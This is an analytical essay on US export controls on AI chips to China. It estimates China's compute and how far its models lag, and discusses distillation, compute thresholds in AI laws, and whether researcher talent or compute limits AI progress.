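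Rented chips are very hard to count because data centre owners don't have to publish their customer lists. In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimated that rented chips made up more than a third of China's computing power. By November it was using a new estimation model and put the share at about a fifth. It thinks rented clusters still provide a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, since they are larger than clusters of Chinese chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims confidence in its total only "within an order of magnitude".

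Converting chips into a common unit adds further uncertainty. For 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate of the number of smuggled chips was 24 percent higher than that of CNAS (2025), a security think tank whose model Epoch AI partly borrowed. The gap widened to 54 percent in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI thought a larger share of the chips were recent models.

Washington has approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia H200s for sale to China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so on paper these chips would provide about as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Counting them as delivered would therefore greatly overstate China's computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. Hindustan Times reports that China has in effect blocked imports of the chip.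 Many H200s are reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

### Do the controls help Chinese chip makers?

Supporters of the controls point to how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have left SMIC stuck with old technology, and that Huawei can't make up for poor chips by producing more of them. Even if Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, their combined computing power would equal 5 percent of Nvidia's in the first year, 4 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third.

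This is good evidence that Huawei can't replace Nvidia soon. In this scenario, Huawei's production grows fivefold, but its percentage falls because Nvidia grows even faster. Nvidia would probably have grown very fast without any controls, so the falling percentage isn't evidence that the controls are becoming more effective. Huawei's output is also a small part of what Chinese companies use. Feith, arguing for the controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States in 2026, a ratio of at least 50 to 1. Yet the Institute for Progress puts the American lead in computing power for training at about 16 to 1. Most of the difference comes from American-designed chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented.

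Nvidia has long opposed the controls. It said the worldwide rule of January 2025 would "do nothing to enhance US security" and risked squandering America's technological lead, as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Nvidia wants to sell more chips, but there is also a serious argument that a shortage of foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers customers they wouldn't otherwise have. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its models on chips from its own subsidiary because of the latest restrictions. Epoch AI describes a possible feedback loop in which Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's chips find faults in its software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has less reason to want Nvidia's chips.

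Export controls on chips give Chinese firms more reason to make their own, but controls on chipmaking equipment make that harder to do. So far the second effect seems stronger, since Huawei can't make nearly enough chips for its existing customers. Controls on chips without controls on equipment would be much easier to criticise.

Allowing H200 sales should have tested Nvidia's argument that Chinese companies might lose interest in Huawei's chips if they could buy good American ones. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the sales partly by saying that they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". But Beijing prevented the test because it preferred to protect its own chip makers, even during a severe shortage. This suggests that China would be trying to replace American chips whatever Washington did now. The earlier controls may still have encouraged that effort, because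 Beijing may be so determined to be self-sufficient as a result of Washington cutting off its supply before.

In the first half of 2026, Chinese policy was the binding constraint on legal imports of the H200, which also complicates any claim that American controls limit China's computing power.

### What limited the policy?

American control over chips was strong enough because Huawei had no good substitute. Politicians who kept changing their minds, or a lack of people to enforce the policy, could have limited it instead.

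In 2025 the United States had only eight export-control officers stationed abroad, and just one for all of Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026, and could reach 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress approves the money. These officers visit data centres and warehouses to check that chips are where they should be. A warehouse visit in December 2025 helped build the case involving $510 million worth of servers.

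More officers should also make fines a stronger deterrent. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million of equipment to China without licences. The bureau described this as the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods. Smuggled servers may sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler could gain between 50% and 100% of that price. If one scheme in four led to the maximum fine, the expected fine would be 50% of the goods' value, just enough to cancel the smaller gain. Cancelling the larger gain would require the maximum fine in one scheme out of two. The threat of prison strengthens the deterrent, though mainly for people whom American prosecutors can reach.

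But officers could do nothing about chips that Chinese companies were renting legally. If the extra staff had been there from the beginning and had halved smuggling, China would have had 11 percent less computing power, based on Institute for Progress figures. A ban on large-scale renting could have removed up to 24 percent, and the government continued to allow such renting for 18 months after it shelved the worldwide rule without a replacement.

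The rules for other products were no steadier. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. It suspended its blacklist of half-owned affiliates after China threatened to withhold rare earths. On 31 May 2026 the bureau stated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Yet firms that had bought chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter enforcement. The government added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, after investigating it for more than two years.

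Political inconsistency therefore probably limited the policy more than a lack of staff did, at least until November 2026. But the bureau expects the new rule to bring about a hundred more licence applications a year, and someone has to check who the customers of foreign data centres are. People in the industry also told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might smuggle their chips into China instead. Twenty officers could easily be too few for all this, so staff may become the binding constraint in 2027 if the government wants to enforce the rule, which ChinaTalk doubts.

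The law might be another limit. The bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and it had asked Congress for new powers over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority under existing law. A data centre that loses its customers would therefore have an obvious argument to make in court. The Remote Access Security Act, which would help settle the matter, passed the House of Representatives by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

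A second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require AI chips to be able to verify their location. This would save officers' time by letting them concentrate on chips that had gone missing or appeared in the wrong country. Nvidia has built the technology and offers it as an option, but opposes making it compulsory. Reuters reported in late November that the bill might become part of the annual defence act in December.

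### The missing comparison

Measuring how far the controls have limited China requires a comparison with a China that could have bought any chip it could afford since 2022. That alternative can't be observed and is surprisingly hard to imagine. Chinese companies would certainly have bought many more Nvidia chips, but TSMC and the memory makers can't meet existing demand, so at least in 2026 many of those chips would have come out of other customers' orders. Chinese developers also have less money than American ones. Chan testified to a congressional committee in April 2026 that access to capital, as well as computing power, constrained them. Huawei would have had access to TSMC's factories and Korean memory, but fewer customers would have had to buy its chips. Beijing might also have restricted imports even without the US controls.

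For these reasons, some of the American lead of about 16 to 1 would exist without the controls, so the ratio doesn't measure their effect.

The effect of leakproof controls is easier to estimate. The Institute for Progress expected China to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, about 65 percent of them from American-designed chips. Without those chips, China would have about 3.1 million. The forecast predates the November rule and leaves out any extra chips Chinese firms would make in response, but it gives an idea of how much computing power leaks and legal sales would add.

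Prices show that the controls bind. Chinese buyers wouldn't pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for a smuggled server if they could easily get one legally. But the markup doesn't show how many more servers they would buy at the normal price. Expansión reports that black-market prices doubled within a few months in 2026, but this doesn't show it either, because AI hardware was becoming more expensive everywhere.

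The February 2027 deadline may provide better evidence. Some Southeast Asian operators wrote contracts that let them cut off Chinese customers if American rules changed. If many of them cut those customers off, rents for Nvidia chips in Malaysia should fall as operators look for new customers, and prices for smuggled chips in China should rise faster than prices elsewhere. If neither happens, either the bureau isn't enforcing the rule or Chinese companies relied less on rented chips than these estimates suggest.

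## Does limiting chips limit what AI developers can build?

The US government restricts China's access to chips because it wants to hold back Chinese AI models. A chip shortage won't necessarily hold them back, since developers can find ways to build good models with less computing power.

More compute does make models better. Developers measure how badly a language model predicts text with a number called the loss, which falls as they use more compute in training. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this estimate of the relationship:

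loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and 1.7 is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. A developer limited to 10^21 operations has a loss 0.18 higher than one with 10^22. With 10^24 operations instead of 10^25, the loss is only 0.06 higher.

No developer can use all of a country's chips for one model. Blablová and Rahman (2025) point out in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that dozens of Chinese developers were sharing a limited supply of Huawei chips, which made it much harder, though not impossible, for any of them to train a frontier model. Even Huawei's own AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI.

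### How long does a shortage delay a developer?

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new technique lets a developer train an equally good model with half the operations, the developer's effective compute doubles without any new chips.

Suppose a leader has D times as much physical compute as a follower, both use the same methods, and the effective compute of both grows by a factor of g every year. The follower then has as much effective compute today as the leader had some time ago. That delay, in years, is

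lag = ln(D) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If physical compute quadruples every year and methods become three times as efficient, g is 12. A tenfold deficit then puts the follower 2.30/2.48 = 0.93 years behind, or about 11 months. Because of the logarithms, a hundredfold deficit would only double this to 22 months.

Published estimates give similar answers. *Meek Models* uses yearly growth of 2.8 times for methods and, from data up to 2022, 5 times for the compute in training runs, so g is 14. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites compute growth of 4.1 times for notable models, which would make g about 11.5. For the deficit, Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of 7 to 1. The Institute for Progress's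 ratio for training compute was about 16 to 1. Combining these figures gives a lag of between 9 and 14 months.

Export controls account for only part of the deficit. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

The formula assumes that capability depends only on effective compute and that both developers get new methods at the same time. If the follower learned of each new method six months late, a tenfold deficit would mean a lag of nearly 14 months instead of 11. The formula also assumes that the deficit stays the same. The table shows what happens if an initially tenfold deficit grows while the leader's physical compute quadruples and everyone's methods triple in efficiency each year.

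| Follower's physical compute each year | Months added to the lag each year | Time until the follower reaches the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | 0 | 11 months |
| Doubles | 3.3 | 15 months |
| Stays the same | 6.7 | 25 months |

The middle row could plausibly describe China's future if it had only its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's would roughly halve each year until 2028 as Huawei runs out of foreign memory, so the deficit in new chips would double each year.

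Even in the bottom row, a follower who never gets another chip reaches the leader's present level in about two years. A limit on chips therefore mostly delays the follower. It could keep the follower below that level permanently only if methods also stopped improving, so that the follower's effective compute stopped growing. Chan similarly told Congress that controls can slow China in the near term but are unlikely to halt its progress.

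The value of that time depends on how people use it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that if democracies slow their AI development by more than their lead over China, China will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. If no lead is ever big enough, the extra months won't be used for caution.

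### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models that customers can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these comparisons are a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States.

Estimates of how far Chinese and open-weight models lag behind the leading models use different measures. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from right and wrong answers, then looks for when American models had the same ability as a given Chinese model. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports separate estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mozilla, which advocates open models, used data on how long a task AI systems can complete, according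 to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks, some of them private. Epoch AI has its own index of capabilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score.

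| Estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models | 4–7, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models, by length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public benchmarks | 4–6 |
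| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own benchmarks put V4 Pro about two months behind. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a public set of science questions, close to the 96 percent scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more reliable. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis found a roughly steady gap, while CAISI found a widening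 one.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until the next release, so launch-day figures show it at its smallest. Raschka adds that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which none of these comparisons can include.

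As of late 2026, Chinese AI models trail American ones by roughly six months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. It also reports that the gap might widen to nine months as renting chips and copying American models become harder. GLM's developer has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

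But a model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the Chrome browser in July 2026. It averaged 32 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. Those models gained full control of the target in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. Models also improve so quickly that a ranking can be out of date within weeks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September.

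A six-month lag is still shorter than the 9 to 14 months that the formula predicts. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, six months corresponds to a deficit of only about 3.5 to 1. Chinese developers therefore seem to get between two and five times as much out of their compute as the formula assumes. This may overstate their advantage, because American companies don't put all their extra chips into training their best public model.

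Chips also can't be the only factor in the lag. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI compute and faces no export controls, yet its open-weight model Ergo was 177 days behind in December, nearly twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It saves compute because the stronger model's developer has already used compute to find out how to solve a problem. The developer training on its outputs can buy the answer once and reuse it throughout training.

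NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

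On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation, according to The Korea Times. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

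All of these people have a stake in the answer, so outside opinions are useful. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that Kimi K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone" (quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*). Chan points to original methods that Chinese developers have published and American researchers have recognised. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to the results but doesn't come close to fully explaining them.

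Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is slight evidence that its developer relied on copying American models. American companies put safeguards on their public models that restrict help with cyberattacks, so a developer copying them would find few good examples of hacking. A model trained mostly on its developer's own work should have less trouble in that area. But Kimi K3 may instead be weak at hacking because training data on it is harder to make.

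The dispute matters for chip policy because distillation requires access to American models, which their developers can restrict without an export rule. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026, and a rule on renting chips followed in November. If the gap now widens, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

### Do better methods help the small as much as the large?

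Chinese developers have also worked hard on efficiency, largely because they had to. Chan describes how they activate only part of a model for each word, compress its numbers into less precise formats and simplify how it keeps track of long texts. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 specialised sub-networks at a time. Moonshot says its new design is about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous one, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. With g at 12, an advantage of that size would be worth more than four months if no one else had it. But Moonshot publishes much of its work, and American developers can use the same ideas on many more chips.

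Some methods also work better on more chips. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin* tried to reproduce this estimate by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time, and found that together the improvements made the models less than 10 times more efficient. Adding improvements from other studies still left the total below 100 times.

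Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as models grow. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly easy target for the loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. On a logarithmic scale, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct to this switch and to a better balance between model size and data. They conclude that progress in methods has favoured developers with more compute.

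This would make chip limits more effective. In the extreme case, where all efficiency gains came from scale, the delay formula would include only the growth of physical compute. A tenfold deficit would then mean a lag of ln(10)/ln(4) = 1.66 years, or 20 months instead of 11. The measured gap of about six months makes that extreme hard to believe. The experiments also used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to frontier models requires a very long extrapolation.

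*Meek Models*, which has the same lead author, suggests instead that a developer can stay far behind in compute and still end up with nearly as good a model as the leader. It compares a leader whose spending grows 3.6-fold every year with a developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods. With the paper's figures, the difference in loss between their models grows for a little over three years and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute improves the leader's model less. But this result depends on new methods helping small developers as much as large ones, which *On the Origin* disputes.

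A small difference in loss can also matter a lot in practice. If one model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time and another 97 percent, the first will complete a 50-step task 61 percent of the time and the second 22 percent. Gundlach and colleagues find a similar effect when they model multi-step tasks, where the leader's advantage lasts longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which extends their model, points out that benchmark accuracy has a ceiling, so weaker models will tend to catch up on benchmarks even when the models are far apart in other respects.

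The loss formula also describes a shrinking part of the work, pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026. The share for post-training, in which developers improve the model further, often by rewarding it for solving problems, rose from about 5 to 55 percent. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds when models learn from solving problems instead of from a fixed body of text.

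### Running models instead of training them

A developer can also get better answers by letting a finished model work on each problem for longer. *Meek Models* discusses a hypothesis that compute used this way and compute used in training can replace each other, so that a developer who halves training compute can reach the same performance by doubling the compute used for each answer.

That trade is attractive to someone with one very important problem but expensive for a company with millions of customers. Chip limits should therefore hold back the wide use of AI more than they hold back a single dangerous use, such as a carefully planned cyberattack. However, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports that performance usually improves with more running time over a substantial range and then levels off.

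Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training it, but they still need chips to run it. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points lower on Artificial Analysis's index than the best open model overall. Restricting chips therefore gives a government some leverage over who can use a published model well, but little over anyone who already has a few dozen chips.

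Chip controls may even encourage developers to publish their model weights. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies do this partly because they don't have enough chips to serve customers themselves. If he is right, controls meant to hold back Chinese models have helped to spread them.

### Laws that use compute as a threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra precautions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California and New York use 10^26. These thresholds rely on the assumption that compute tracks capability closely enough to identify the models that need those precautions.

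In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that relying on compute thresholds is unlikely to work because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small new models often outperform much larger old ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that barely add to its training compute. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, used alongside other measures of risk.

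How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date depends on how fast methods become more efficient, which is disputed. If methods improve 2.8-fold every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. If they improve only as fast as *On the Origin* found for small models, less than a hundredfold in 11 years, the same fall would take at least five and a half years. Developers who are short of chips may be the most likely to build a dangerous model below the threshold, since they have the strongest reason to use less computation.

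Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, adds that a training threshold misses the compute developers spend running a model. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability if one uses far more compute when it runs. This objection is strongest for compute spent after release. California's law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold, and the EU's counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, so the shift towards post-training doesn't by itself let a developer avoid the thresholds.

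Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test, and regulators can later use tests of the finished model to decide what precautions it needs. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a poor measure of risk, because a filter only has to be roughly right. It is less convincing if dangerous models start to fall below the threshold, since regulators who test only models above it won't find them.

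Legislators have kept compute thresholds but rely on them less. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, partly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. It reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, classify a model below it as a systemic risk, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it poses no such risk.

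The Commission's power to add individual models is probably the best protection against efficient newcomers, if someone notices them in time. A revenue test could easily miss them, because a company can build a very capable model before it earns much money. Moonshot had only about 300 employees when it released Kimi K3.

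## Is expert talent a bottleneck in building AI, and who can use it?

A company as small as Moonshot needs few experts but may depend heavily on the ones it has. Good AI researchers could also be harder to find than chips. If so, limits on chips matter less than many governments assume, and anyone who can move or withhold researchers has some power over how AI develops.

### What researchers said in 2022

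In mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, CSET asked American AI researchers what was holding them back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey in detail. CSET collected addresses for 27,172 people at American institutions who had published in leading AI journals or conferences since 2016, and for 3,894 people in industry found through LinkedIn. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, together less than 2 percent of the list. About two thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities.

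Respondents rated what had made their most significant recent project succeed. Ninety percent called specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. Fifty-two percent said they would first hire researchers or engineers if their budget doubled, while about a fifth chose compute and a similar share chose data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of compute.

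The importance ratings are weak evidence of a shortage, because people can consider a skill essential and have plenty of it. The budget question is much better evidence, because asking what people would do with extra money is close to asking which input would add the most per extra dollar. Compute also mattered, since 76 percent of respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough of it.

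AI researchers also have an interest in saying that they matter most. But they had a reason to exaggerate their need for compute too, because the US government was considering a $2.25 billion national research programme that would give them more. When Gelles and colleagues asked which government resources would be useful, 325 people chose grants, 268 chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Self-interest therefore probably doesn't explain the whole result.

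The exception was people who already used a lot of compute. They worried more about getting enough in future and changed their plans more often because of shortages. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute was limiting work on the largest models, but point out that few researchers do such work. Those few include the people building the systems that governments most want to control. For ordinary AI research, the survey supports CSET's warning that compute isn't an "all-purpose lever" for promoting progress.

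### What frontier companies pay for

Frontier companies spend heavily on both talent and compute. The *AI Talent Report*, published by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers in January 2025, puts labour at 29 to 49 percent of these companies' costs. Most of their research compute is used for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90 percent for work that never directly became part of a product.

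Spending shares give a rough measure of how much each input matters. If a company spends efficiently, getting 1 percent more of an input raises research effort by 1 percent times that input's share of research spending. With a third of the budget going to staff and the rest to compute, 10 percent more researchers would raise research effort by about 3 percent, while 10 percent more compute would raise it by nearly 7 percent.

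This doesn't make compute the bottleneck, because 10 percent more compute also costs twice as much as 10 percent more researchers. As with memory and power, it is more revealing to ask which input companies can't get enough of even when they have the money. In 2026 such a shortage was easier to show for chips than for researchers, since TSMC was turning away orders from its largest customers.

Frontier researchers are divided on whether talent is a bottleneck. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit on automating AI research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. But one scientist at a frontier company called human time "a very key constraint on progress". Another scientist, who had left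 a frontier company, suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. These interviews don't directly update the CSET survey, because they covered automating research rather than people's own projects, and 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

### Can more thinking replace more chips?

Extra researchers might save compute by designing better experiments and dropping bad ideas early, but they still have to test the remaining ideas, and even a well-designed test uses some compute.

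Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure this at frontier companies. They used the constant-elasticity formula, in which σ measures how easily one input replaces another, and estimated σ from how companies responded to prices:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

K is the compute a company uses for research, H is its staff, w is the wage and r is the price of renting a unit of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. Then σ is 1 if companies respond by using twice as much compute per employee, and 0 if they don't change the mix.

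Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. There are only 27 observations, roughly one per company per year, and most of the figures involve some guesswork.

| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu estimated it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business data company | Includes people who don't do research |
| Wages | DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for some years, otherwise mostly job advertisements and salary websites | Many figures are rough |
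| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices for the chips each company was probably using | The mix of chips is a guess |
| Research compute | One third of each company's training compute | Rests on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The basic estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 2.58, which means that companies can very easily substitute one for the other. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6 percent more compute per employee.

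Whitfill and Wu then considered that larger models may need larger experiments. A test that was informative for a small model in 2018 might reveal little about a model a thousand times as large. So they replaced the amount of research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions.

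The answer reverses because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a unit of compute falls by 90 percent and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, a near-frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. Companies buy far more raw compute as it gets cheaper, which looks like easy substitution, but they also keep paying for experiments as those get more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

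Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation with different samples and methods:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is an exception. It is below 1, which implies that researchers and compute are complements, although its margin of error includes 1. Changing how they calculate one price is enough to remove the evidence for easy substitution.

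The experiments version has a worse problem. Because Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, they also assume that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. They admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts nearly the same numbers on both sides of the equation when they add training compute to it. That would produce a close fit whatever companies were doing, and it could push the estimate of σ towards zero. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 nine times as much compute went to experiments as to final training runs, which is far from one third. The definitions differ, and a wrong ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

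Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which companies randomly give some research teams more staff and others more compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But people in the industry report that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. So although a good idea may take little compute to find, testing it at full scale takes a lot. For frontier developers, that makes near-frontier experiments a more realistic measure than raw compute. A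 σ of exactly zero still seems too extreme, because a good researcher can often tell which experiments aren't worth running.

### When AI does the research

Developers are now trying to automate the work of AI researchers. OpenAI aims to safely build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026), but Fortune (2026) reports that the company admits it doesn't yet know how to get all the way there safely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI system will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds the condition "given enough compute".

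That condition matters because an AI system that can do a researcher's job would relieve a shortage of talent but might still be short of chips to run experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe progress in AI methods like this:

speed of progress = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of existing methods, F is the combined research effort from people, AI systems and compute, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, methods improve more slowly in percentage terms as they get better, unless research effort grows. The exponent λ is at most 1, to account for researchers duplicating each other's work.

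Suppose AI systems can fully replace human researchers while the number of chips stays fixed. As methods improve, the same chips can run more AI researchers. If σ is above 1, those extra researchers keep adding to research effort, and progress can accelerate without limit as long as φ + λ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of experiments caps research effort. Progress could then accelerate without limit only if φ were greater than 1, but in that case human researchers could have produced the same acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

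Cunningham and colleagues avoid needing to know σ by asking how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. They measure improvement with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which tripling the efficiency of AI methods adds about 7 points. In the past, tripling efficiency took about three times as much research effort. For AI progress to keep accelerating on its own, those 7 points must therefore make research more than three times as productive, a gain of roughly 15 percent per point.

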